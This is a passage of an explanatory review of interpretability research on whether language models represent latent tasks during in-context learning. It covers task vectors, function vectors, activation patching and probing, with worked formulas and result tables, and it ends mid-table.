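# Do large language models infer latent task structure in context? The evidence from task vectors and function vectors

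## What does it mean to infer a latent task from a prompt?

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to perform a task specified in its prompt, by examples or instructions, without any change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model continues with "Yellow". Each complete pair is a demonstration, and the final input, "Corn", is the query. The latent task is the unstated rule that links each input to its output, in this case naming the food's colour.

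The model may have answered in two steps, first inferring that the task was to name a colour and then naming the colour of corn. It could also have arrived at "Yellow" without representing any rule, because corn often appears with yellow in text and a prompt full of colour words makes another colour word likely. The two-step explanation became testable in 2023, when Hendel and colleagues, and also Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, reported that a single vector from inside the model can produce much of the demonstrations' effect.

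### Where a task could sit inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters used in many of the experiments on this question, has 28 layers.

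Each layer adds its output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out as a sum: the vector at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the last token position, Todd and colleagues write one layer's update as

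$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head. The perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. An attention head assigns the current and earlier positions weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer.

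The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, which in the example is the final arrow. Only attention heads move information between positions, so anything the earlier demonstration "Apple → Red" contributes to the prediction "Yellow" must reach the final arrow through them. The residual stream at that position, somewhere in the middle layers, is therefore an obvious place to look for a latent task. But information about "Corn" also arrives there, so a vector found there might hold a partly computed answer.

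### The latent-variable account

Let $S$ be the set of demonstrations, $x$ the query, $y$ a possible output and $t$ a possible task. On the latent-variable account, the model's predictions follow

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid S)$$

The factor $p(t \mid S)$ is the probability of each task $t$ given the demonstrations $S$, and $p(y \mid x, t)$ is the probability of output $y$ for the query $x$ if the task is $t$. The demonstrations appear only in $p(t \mid S)$, so on this account they affect the output only through the model's estimate of the task.

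One task Hendel and colleagues used is to return the first item of a list, as in "a,b,c → a". That demonstration is ambiguous because "a" also comes first alphabetically. Suppose that "first in the list" and "alphabetically first" are the only two candidate tasks, each with a starting probability of 0.5. Suppose also that each task gives its own answer with probability 0.9 and each of the other two listed letters with probability 0.05.

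The example "a,b,c → a" leaves both tasks at their starting probability of 0.5, because each gives that output a probability of 0.9. The second example, "d,b,c → d", has a probability of 0.9 under "first in the list" but only 0.05 under "alphabetically first", where the answer should have been "b". Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.025. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.947 for "first in the list" and 0.053 for "alphabetically first".

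Let the query be "f,e,g". The probability of "f" is

$$0.947 \times 0.9 + 0.053 \times 0.05 \approx 0.86$$

while "e" gets about 0.09 and "g" gets 0.05. With the ambiguous demonstration alone, "f" and "e" would have tied at 0.475. A third demonstration as informative as "d,b,c → d" would lift "first in the list" to 0.997 and the answer "f" to almost 0.90, and there it would stick, however many demonstrations followed. The remaining errors come from applying the task, and more evidence about which task it is cannot remove them.

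In this calculation, inferring the task means moving probability between tasks without ever picking one. When the demonstrations are ambiguous, the model's state should be a mixture of tasks.

The formula also rests on assumptions that real prompts can break. *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related formula and states the assumptions. Given the task and the query, the demonstrations must carry no further information about the output. The paper's version also has $p(t \mid S, x)$ where the formula above has $p(t \mid S)$, and the query can be dropped only when the choice of query carries no information about the task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the whole prompt in both factors. Leaving out the query is harmless for the letter lists, because any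 list suits both tasks. It fails for a query such as "bonjour", which is evidence for translation from French even without demonstrations.

What the formula describes also depends on which tasks the sum includes. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes retrieval, in which a model updates its probabilities over tasks it saw in training, from generalization to tasks outside the training range. If $t$ ranges only over training tasks, the formula describes retrieval and leaves out learning a new mapping from the prompt.

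### An account with no task in it

A transformer might work in a quite different way. Hendel and colleagues mention nearest-neighbour methods as one possibility: find the demonstration whose input most resembles the query, and reuse its output. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) develop a smoother version in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*. The prediction is a vote among the demonstrated outputs, in which similarity to the query sets the weight of each vote:

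$$\text{vote}(y) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{s(x, x_i)}{\sum_j s(x, x_j)}$$

Here $s(x, x_i)$ measures how similar the query is to the $i$-th demonstrated input, and $w_i$ is that demonstration's share of the total similarity. An output's vote is the sum of the shares of all demonstrations with that output. Suppose the demonstrations are two film reviews, "Great movie" labeled "Positive" and "The worst movie ever" labeled "Negative", and the query is a new review. If its similarity is 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second, "Positive" wins with 0.8 of the vote. No quantity in this calculation represents the task "judge the sentiment", and the demonstrations combine only after the query arrives.

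An attention head is well suited to such a vote because it computes a weighted mix over earlier positions. Han and colleagues looked for this kind of vote in GPT-J on a sentiment dataset of film reviews, where the model's accuracy with demonstrations was 89.6%. For each head, they averaged the demonstrated labels, weighted by the head's attention to each demonstration, and compared the result with the model's own prediction. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, the two agreed in as many as 89.2% of cases. That agreement is high, but it is the best result among 448 heads on a task with two labels, and it does not prove that the model's answer depended on those heads.

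The plain vote can only return outputs that appear in the demonstrations, so it cannot produce "Yellow" from "Red" and "Green", or "f" from "a" and "d". A defender of matching has to add a mechanism for each case. For corn, the demonstrations could raise the probability of colour words in general, and the model's stored association of corn with yellow could determine which one it outputs. For the letters, the model could find the output's position in each demonstrated list and copy the letter at the same position in the query. Neither mechanism requires the model to represent a task before it processes the query, although "copy from the same position" is close to a rule.

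### Why outputs cannot settle the matter

These accounts are hard to test by the model's answers because the latent-variable formula sums over $t$, leaving a function from demonstrations and a query to output probabilities. A network can compute that function without storing $p(t \mid S)$ anywhere. Han and colleagues prove that, under assumptions borrowed from the theory of Xie and colleagues, Bayesian prediction over latent tasks approaches a similarity-weighted vote as the number of demonstrations grows, up to an error term that depends on how much the task's text differs from the training text. A model that follows one formula will then give much the same answers as a model that follows the other.

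Successful predictions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to represent each task by a few new tokens, chose the demonstrations that made those tokens most probable, and gave those demonstrations to larger models. Average accuracy across eight GPT models and eight text-classification datasets improved over their baseline. They interpreted this as support for the view that models infer a latent variable. But demonstrations that identify a task well are also likely to be representative of it, and representative demonstrations would help under the matching account too.

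Behaviour can still rule out particular versions of either account. Language models are sensitive to the order of their demonstrations, but a similarity vote should ignore order, as Han and colleagues concede. The calculation with the letter lists should ignore it too, because the probabilities multiply to the same result in any order. Another behavioural test gives the model a query on which a simple rule and overall similarity to the examples point to different answers. Using such a test, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that transformers lean strongly towards similarity when they generalize from the prompt, whereas large models pretrained on language lean more towards rules. The result for language models is evidence against matching on all surface features. It does not rule out matching on internal features, because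 a similarity measure that registers only the relevant feature gives the same answers as the rule.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

To learn more, researchers have to look at the activations, the vectors that the model computes as it processes a prompt. They do this mainly in two ways, to answer different questions.

In linear decoding, a researcher collects activations from many prompts and gives each a label, such as "first in the list" or "alphabetically first". The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation, and tests it on new prompts. High accuracy means that the activation contains information about the label, but the model may not use that information. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether probes pick out the features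 that a model uses.

Activation patching changes a model's computation by replacing an activation with one saved from another run. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation affects the answer. For in-context learning, the saved activation comes from a prompt with proper demonstrations. The researcher inserts it into a zero-shot prompt, which has the query but no demonstrations, or into a shuffled-label prompt, where inputs and outputs have been randomly re-paired to destroy the task.

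If such an insertion succeeds, it shows that the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Testing whether the activation is necessary takes the reverse experiment, overwriting it in a prompt that works and seeing whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if either of two heads can carry the task alone, restoring one will bring back the behaviour in a broken prompt, but damaging one won't stop the behaviour in a working prompt.

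How much patching reveals also depends on how the two prompts differ. Unlike a bare "Corn →", a prompt with colour demonstrations shows a task, a format (single words after arrows) and a type of answer (colours). If patching an activation from the demonstration prompt into the bare one restores the right answer, any of these could be the reason.

Decoding and patching can give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applied both to a vision transformer that counts shapes in artificial images. In the final layers, a linear decoder recovered the count with over 90% accuracy from positions that contained a shape, but patching those positions didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the decoder did much worse at these positions, but patching them could change the answer from one to two. Attention may have stopped carrying the count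 from those positions to the position that produces the answer by the final layers. This is a small network on an artificial problem, but one clear case is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a decoder can recover from it.

In language models, the split between what a decoder can read and what affects the output can be less clear. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a decoder that predicts whether factual statements are true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They broke the activations into thousands of component features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered both to the decoder and to the model's output flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's True/False answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the decoder flipped 6%, and removing random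 ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The features that mattered mainly to the decoder therefore had a smaller effect on the answers, but they still had one.

### Four tests for a task representation

A vector from inside the model could be many things besides a latent task. Four tests separate the main possibilities.

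1. The representation does not depend on the query. An activation from the prompt that ends in "Corn" may already contain "Yellow", in which case it is an answer in the making. Hendel and colleagues guard against this by computing the vector with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and then applying it to a different one.
2. The model uses the representation. Changing it has to change the output in the direction of the task, which only an intervention such as patching can establish.
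3. The representation carries more than the likely answers. A vector that merely made colour words more probable would often turn "Corn" into "Yellow". The informative comparisons are between tasks that share their possible outputs and differ in the rule, as "first in the list" and "alphabetically first" do.
4. The representation stays the same when the presentation of the task changes. Arrows, questions with answers, or a written instruction to name the colour can all specify one task, and a representation of the task itself should survive the switch.

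Passing one of these tests does not imply passing another. A vector that promotes colour words can be independent of the query, strongly affect the output and work equally well in every format without encoding a rule. Another vector can encode the rule "first in the list" and drive the model's answers, but only in prompts that use arrows. A decoder might also recover the same correct rule in every format, with no trace of the query, from activations that no later part of the model uses.

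Dependence on the query does not by itself refute the latent-variable account, because in Wang and colleagues' version the query is part of the evidence about the task. A vector that changes with the format might also come from a model that has inferred the task correctly and represents it separately for each format. Such a model would lack a single representation of the task shared by all its prompts.

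## Can one hidden vector replace the examples in a prompt?

One hidden vector can replace the examples for many simple tasks, at least in the language models of 2023. In October of that year, Hendel and colleagues took one activation from a prompt with examples and inserted it into a prompt that contained only the query. This recovered most of the accuracy that the examples normally provide.

### The proposed split

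Let $T([S,x])$ be the model's output on the demonstrations $S$ followed by the query $x$. Hendel and colleagues propose that it breaks down as

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ maps the demonstrations $S$ to a vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$ without access to the query, and $f$ uses $\theta$ to map the query to an answer without access to the demonstrations. In learning theory terms, $\mathcal{A}$ is a learning algorithm, and each value of $\theta$ specifies one function from a family, much as a set of coefficients specifies one linear classifier. Hendel and colleagues call $\theta$ the task vector, a name borrowed from earlier work in which it meant something different, a direction in the space of a model's weights.

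As in the latent-variable formula, the demonstrations affect the answer through a single quantity, but here that quantity can be any vector that has the same effect on the answer as the demonstrations.

The equation alone excludes very little. If $\theta$ could be any size, $\mathcal{A}$ could copy all the demonstrations into it and $f$ could run a similarity vote over them. The proposal excludes more because $\theta$ must fit into the state of one token at one layer, which in LLaMA 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. That may still be enough to hold a few one-word examples, so a vector that satisfies the equation could be a compressed record of the demonstrations that later layers match against the query.

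### The procedure

In an ordinary run, the final arrow's state at a middle layer may already hold a partly computed answer, and the later layers can still go back to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues designed their procedure to rule out both. For the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" it runs as follows:

1. Replace the real query with a dummy query and run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
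2. Save the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector $\theta$.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and at layer $L$ overwrite the arrow's state with $\theta$.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and take the model's prediction as the answer.

The saved vector cannot contain anything about corn, because corn wasn't in the first prompt. The second prompt doesn't contain "Red" or "Green", so the layers after $L$ cannot retrieve them. These layers have to get "Corn" from its own position and combine it with whatever $\theta$ supplies. Any other token could take the place of the arrow in the second prompt, since the patch replaces its state and no later token has attended to it.

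Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query instead of using a dummy query. Accuracy was poor, and they don't explain why. Perhaps the model computes a bad state for the arrow because it has never run with attention blocked this way.

They chose the layer $L$ by accuracy on a separate development set. The LLaMA models have 32, 40 and 60 layers, yet accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all three. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) found the peak at layer 15 in the later Llama-3-8B. A peak in the middle makes sense if the model needs several layers to gather information from the demonstrations at the arrow and several more to apply it to a new query. In very late layers, the arrow's state may already encode an answer for "Plum".

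### How much accuracy the vector keeps

The study covers 18 tasks. Six are operations on letters, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the last letter in a list. Four are translations between English and French or Spanish, four are grammatical or lexical (verb forms, plurals, antonyms), and four are factual, such as naming a country's capital. Every answer is a single token. Hendel and colleagues tested seven open models: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion.

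Averaged over tasks, the vector kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of the normal prompt with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or vector, the models reached only 10–20%. Part of any score with the vector may come from what the model would have done anyway, so the share of the *gain* is a fairer measure:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with vector} - \text{accuracy with neither}}{\text{accuracy with demonstrations} - \text{accuracy with neither}}$$

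Applied to each model's average over the 18 tasks, this gives between 80% for GPT-J and 90% for LLaMA 13B, so the headline figure survives the correction. The averages hide a wide spread, however, as these results from Hendel and colleagues show:

| Model | Task | Neither | Vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA 7B | Last letter of a list | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
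| LLaMA 30B | Last letter of a list | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA 30B | First letter of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-J | Lowercase to uppercase | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-J | Uppercase to lowercase | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GPT-J | Next letter | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Spanish to English | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

LLaMA 13B loses almost no accuracy at naming capital cities when the vector replaces the examples. GPT-J loses more than half of its accuracy on lowercasing, although it performs that task perfectly with demonstrations and the vector for uppercasing works well. Pythia 2.8B keeps most of its accuracy when translating from Spanish but little when translating into it. It isn't obvious in advance which of these tasks the vector will work for.

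The "first letter" task tests very little. Given only a list, LLaMA 30B returns the first letter 96% of the time, so the vector can barely improve accuracy. The "last letter" task is much more informative. Given only a list, LLaMA 7B returns the last letter in 3% of cases, but with the vector it does so in every case. The vector came from a prompt with a different query, so it can't have contained the answer. A vector that merely made letters more likely wouldn't explain the result either, because the model has to choose the last letter over the first. In this task, the vector seems to carry information about the rule itself.

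On the next-letter task, the vector beat the full prompt in five of the seven models. Pythia 12B scored 0.96 with the vector and 0.76 with the full prompt. All the accuracies for these two conditions are multiples of 0.02, as 50 test queries per task would produce, so some of the smaller gaps may reflect only one or two answers. A gap of 0.20 is harder to explain by chance. Perhaps the later layers pick up unhelpful information when they can still attend to the demonstrations, or perhaps the real query disturbs the hidden state at the arrow in a way that the dummy query doesn't.

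### Later models and longer answers

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues tested task vectors on two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026). All four models converted text to uppercase perfectly with eight demonstrations, and scored between 87% and 95% with the vector instead. Scores fell further on translation, from 66% to 30% for Llama 3.2-3B and from 71% to 53% for Llama 3.1-8B. The vector recovered little of the models' performance on reversing lists. Xiong and colleagues used task vectors as a baseline for their own method, and their tasks are not identical to those of 2023, so the figures don't measure a decline from older models to newer ones. They do show that the effect is not limited to LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia.

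The effect also doesn't depend on one-token answers. Tikhonov and colleagues built 3,096 tasks from a collection of written instructions and had a language model score Llama-3-8B's answers from 0 to 10, separately for format and correctness. In one case, inserting a vector at a single position led the model to translate a whole English sentence into French, whereas with only the query it had paraphrased the sentence in English. But such successes were limited to a small subset of the tasks. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, so the vector often seems to have conveyed what kind of answer to give without being enough to produce the right one.

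### When the vector and the examples disagree

The main procedure removes the demonstrations before testing the vector, so it doesn't show what happens when both are present, as they are in normal use. Hendel and colleagues therefore gave the model demonstrations of one task and, at the final arrow, inserted the vector of another task that takes the same inputs. For example, they inserted the vector for uppercasing after demonstrations such as "a → b".

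| Demonstrations show | Vector comes from | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no vector inserted | Accuracy on the vector's task, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last letter of a list | First letter of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In all three cases the model mostly performed the vector's task, even though the prompt still contained contrary examples. Hendel and colleagues infer that the model relies mainly on the vector and makes little use of the examples.

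The verbs are the best evidence for this. In the main experiment, no model produced a gerund from a bare verb, yet here the inserted vector produced one 95% of the time, even though the prompt was full of past tenses. Uppercasing is nearly as good evidence, since no model did that unprompted either. The lists are weak evidence because a LLaMA model tends to return the first letter of a list anyway, so a vector that only erased "last letter" might have scored about as well. Inserting the "last letter" vector after "first letter" demonstrations would have been a harder test.

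The results also don't include how often the model still performed the demonstrated task. With the uppercasing vector, 23% of answers were wrong. If most of these were the next letter, the demonstrations still had considerable influence, but a mixture of other errors might only mean that the inserted vector worked imperfectly.

### Vectors from the same task lie close together

If $\theta$ represents the task, it should change little when the examples or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying both. Each task formed its own cluster in a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay near each other. In the original high-dimensional space, vectors of one task were also closer to each other than to vectors of other tasks.

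Clusters like these could form even if the vectors don't represent a rule. The prompts for the capitals task all contain countries and capitals, so vectors that encoded only the topic of the prompt would also group together. Tasks whose prompts look alike provide stronger evidence. Examples are next letter and previous letter, which pair the same letters in opposite directions, and the tasks of giving the first or last letter of a list. Separate clusters for the two tasks in each pair are hard to explain by topic alone.

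Tasks of the same category, such as translation tasks, also appear near each other in the plot. Hendel and colleagues take this as further evidence that the vectors capture the task. This evidence is weaker than the separation between tasks, because t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between clusters and tasks in one category tend to share vocabulary.

### Does the model normally work this way?

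Hendel and colleagues conclude that in-context learning works by "compressing a given training set into a single task vector". Their accuracy results support only a weaker claim, that a vector computed without the real query can be sufficient for much of the behaviour. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say that researchers often claim to have found *the* mechanism when their evidence shows only that a component is sufficient, and the model may be able to produce the same behaviour in other ways.

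In an ordinary prompt, the demonstrations can affect the answer by at least two other routes. Layers after $L$ can attend to them directly. The query also comes after the demonstrations, so the states at "Corn" may already reflect the task when the final arrow attends to them. The procedure deliberately removes both routes by using a zero-shot prompt, where nothing comes before "Corn", so it can't measure what they normally contribute. Their absence might account for the missing 10–20% of accuracy, though leftover traces of the dummy query could also account for some of it.

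The conflict experiment leaves the first of these routes open and partly tests necessity, because overwriting the arrow's state in a working prompt disrupted the demonstrated task. But the patch replaced everything in that state, including any information about the query. It may also have changed what the later layers read, because where an attention head attends depends partly on the state at the current position. With an uppercasing vector there, heads may not attend to next-letter examples that they would otherwise have used. So even if the model makes little use of the demonstrations after the patch, it may still use them considerably in a normal run.

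Another concern is that the patch creates a combination that doesn't occur when the model runs normally. The vector comes from a real run, but after the patch, the arrow's state reflects several demonstrations while the prompt contains none. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but influence the output under an intervention. Such a pathway could produce the right answer through a process the model doesn't normally use.

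Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models to test which interventions would work through them. The risk was greatest for interventions trained to succeed. On one task, 81–100% of the successes of such a method depended mainly on the planted pathways. Hendel and colleagues searched only over the layer $L$ and copied the activation unchanged, which gave them far less freedom to find an artificial pathway. Their result is therefore safer than one from a trained intervention, though it could still depend on such a pathway.

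Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and have one-token answers, and that harder tasks, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector. They also acknowledge that they don't explain how the model forms the vector or how later layers use it. In 2025, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* still called the mechanism poorly understood.

The procedure could hardly have revealed the mechanism, because it transplants the arrow's entire state at layer $L$. That state contains the results of all the earlier layers at that position, so patching it as a whole cannot show which attention heads brought the task there. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring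 the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", even though the circuit also needs the head, because that output already includes the information the head copied.

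## Which attention heads carry the task?

Ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads carry enough information to reproduce much of the demonstrations' effect. Todd and colleagues found these heads by patching one at a time, then added their outputs together to form what they call a function vector. Unlike Hendel and colleagues' task vector, which copies everything at the last position, a function vector contains only what a few known heads wrote there.

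Todd and colleagues first averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added this average at the last token of a prompt containing only a query. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average state therefore contained some information about the task, along with much else. The researchers then narrowed the search to attention heads because only heads can bring information from the demonstrations to the last token.

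### Scoring one head at a time

The method starts from prompts that work. For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues collect a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts, each with ten demonstrations and a query, on which the model ranks the correct answer first. Let $a_{\ell j}(p)$ be the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $p$. The head's mean output for the task is

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

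The demonstrations and the query differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging cancels much of what is specific to any one prompt. It keeps what the prompts have in common, which includes the task but also the format and the type of answer.

The method then turns to shuffled-label prompts, 25 per task. An antonym prompt of this kind might pair "hot" with "slow" and "fast" with "cold" before it asks about "good". While the model processes such a prompt $\tilde p$, the researchers replace one head's output with its mean from the working prompts and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ changes. They call this change the causal indirect effect:

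$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ after the prompt $\tilde p$. If "bad" has a probability of 0.30 after the shuffled prompt and 0.34 after the patch, the head's effect is 0.04. Averaging over the 25 shuffled prompts in each task's set $\tilde P_t$, and then over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of tasks, gives the head's average indirect effect:

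$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{25\,|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

For GPT-J, the average covers 18 tasks. On each, the model does better with ten demonstrations than it would by always giving the most common answer.

The shuffled prompts have the same format and the same kinds of outputs as the working prompts, so a head that only conveys "answer in French" has little to restore and should score low. To score high, a head has to supply the relation between inputs and outputs, which the shuffling destroyed.

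The screen is imperfect. A list of countries and capitals suggests the capitals task even when the pairs are wrong, and Todd and colleagues acknowledge that models can guess some tasks from incorrect demonstrations. The function vector also uses each selected head's entire mean output, so if a head conveys both the rule and the answer type, both end up in the vector.

### Where the heads are

No single head restores a task. The largest average effect is about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so even the best head raises the probability of the right answer by only a few percentage points. Todd and colleagues therefore take the top heads as a group. They settled on ten for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks began to level off there, although some tasks kept improving with more. For other models they scaled the number roughly with the total:

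| Model | Heads in total | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 |

The selected heads make up about 2–3% of each model's attention heads. This is a practical cutoff, and the method doesn't imply a sharp boundary between heads that carry the task and heads that don't.

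Most of the high-scoring heads are in the early-middle or middle layers. In GPT-NeoX, they cluster between layers 10 and 20 of 44. GPT-J has at least one outlier in its top ten, a head in layer 24 of 28.

On prompts with demonstrations, the top ten heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the demonstrated outputs, such as "cold" after "hot". Induction heads behave similarly, but only three of the ten also attend this way on repeated random tokens. The model has already read "hot" when it processes "cold", so the state at "cold" can carry information about the relation between the two words.

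Todd and colleagues use the same heads for every task, and the ranking of heads in GPT-J is fairly consistent from task to task. They selected the heads on tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, such as translation. Vectors built from these heads also work on tasks whose answers appear in the query, such as picking the fruit from a list that also contains animals, so the heads are not specific to the tasks used to select them.

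### From heads to a vector

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of selected heads. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their mean outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Todd and colleagues apply the function vector $v_t$ by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, so that $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$. They usually do this about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 in GPT-J, 15 in GPT-NeoX and 26 in Llama 2 70B.

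Adding all the heads' outputs at layer 9 changes the model's normal order of operations. The head in layer 24 of GPT-J, for example, ordinarily writes its output near the end. As a check, Todd and colleagues instead added each head's mean output at its own layer. On GPT-J's zero-shot prompts, this worked about as well for most of their six main tasks, but worse for English-to-French translation and better for the past tense. The effect therefore doesn't depend on adding all the outputs at once.

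Because the vector is inserted at a single point, researchers can test it at different layers. It works best in the early and middle layers, and its effect falls steeply about two-thirds of the way through the model, after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The vector seems to need later layers to carry out the task, since adding it late should also work if it directly raised the probability of the answer.

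### How much accuracy the function vector recovers

The main results average over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses, and plurals. Todd and colleagues added the vector to zero-shot prompts and to shuffled-label prompts with ten demonstrations.

| Model and intervention | Shuffled-label accuracy | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing added | 39.1% | 5.5% |
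| GPT-J, average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, nothing added | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing added | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These accuracies cover only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations. Accuracy with proper demonstrations is therefore 100%, and the figures measure how much of that accuracy the vector preserves. In the zero-shot setting, the vector recovers 55% of the gain from demonstrations for GPT-J and 82% for Llama 2 70B. Including the queries that GPT-J gets wrong with demonstrations lowered its accuracy slightly, and on only a few tasks.

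Without the function vector, GPT-J scores 39.1% on shuffled-label prompts and 5.5% on zero-shot prompts, so the format, the kinds of words and any hints that survive the shuffling already help a great deal. Adding the function vector raises accuracy to 90.8% on shuffled-label prompts but only 57.5% on zero-shot prompts. Much of the zero-shot shortfall may therefore come from missing information about the format and the expected type of answer, rather than from a poor representation of the rule.

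The average hidden state shows a more extreme version of the same pattern. It nearly matches the function vector on shuffled-label prompts but barely helps on zero-shot prompts. This may be because adding a complete average state to the existing one brings in much that is irrelevant to the task. The 24.3% for antonyms at layer 12 also suggests that this method's results depend heavily on the task and the layer.

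Accuracy with function vectors also varies widely across the six tasks behind the average. In a separate zero-shot experiment on GPT-J, Todd and colleagues report accuracy of 83.2% for capital cities and 70.5% for capitalizing, but 48.2% for antonyms, 44.7% for French and 19.7% for past tenses. On 34 additional tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. GPT-J's vectors had little effect on a few tasks, including synonyms and judging the sentiment of a review.

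### Other templates and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues extracted the vectors from prompts that mark each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:". To test whether the vectors depend on those markers, they tried 20 other templates on GPT-J, with markers such as "Input" and "Output" or "x" and "f(x)", and different punctuation and line breaks. Zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. On shuffled-label prompts, the averages were 76.2% and 32.3%.

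The vector still works when the template changes, but less well. The size of the loss varies, with a reported spread of 16.7 percentage points around the zero-shot average. Each template still presents an input followed by a slot for the output, so the test provides little evidence about larger changes, such as a different type of question or another language.

Ordinary sentences are a more demanding test. Todd and colleagues inserted query words into sentences such as 'The word "x", means' and let GPT-J continue. For "limitless", the unmodified model wrote "without limits", but with the antonym vector it wrote "finite". The antonym vector succeeded in 46.0–67.7% of cases, depending on the sentence. The ranges for all six tasks were:

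| Task | Accuracy without vector | Accuracy with vector |
|---|---|---|
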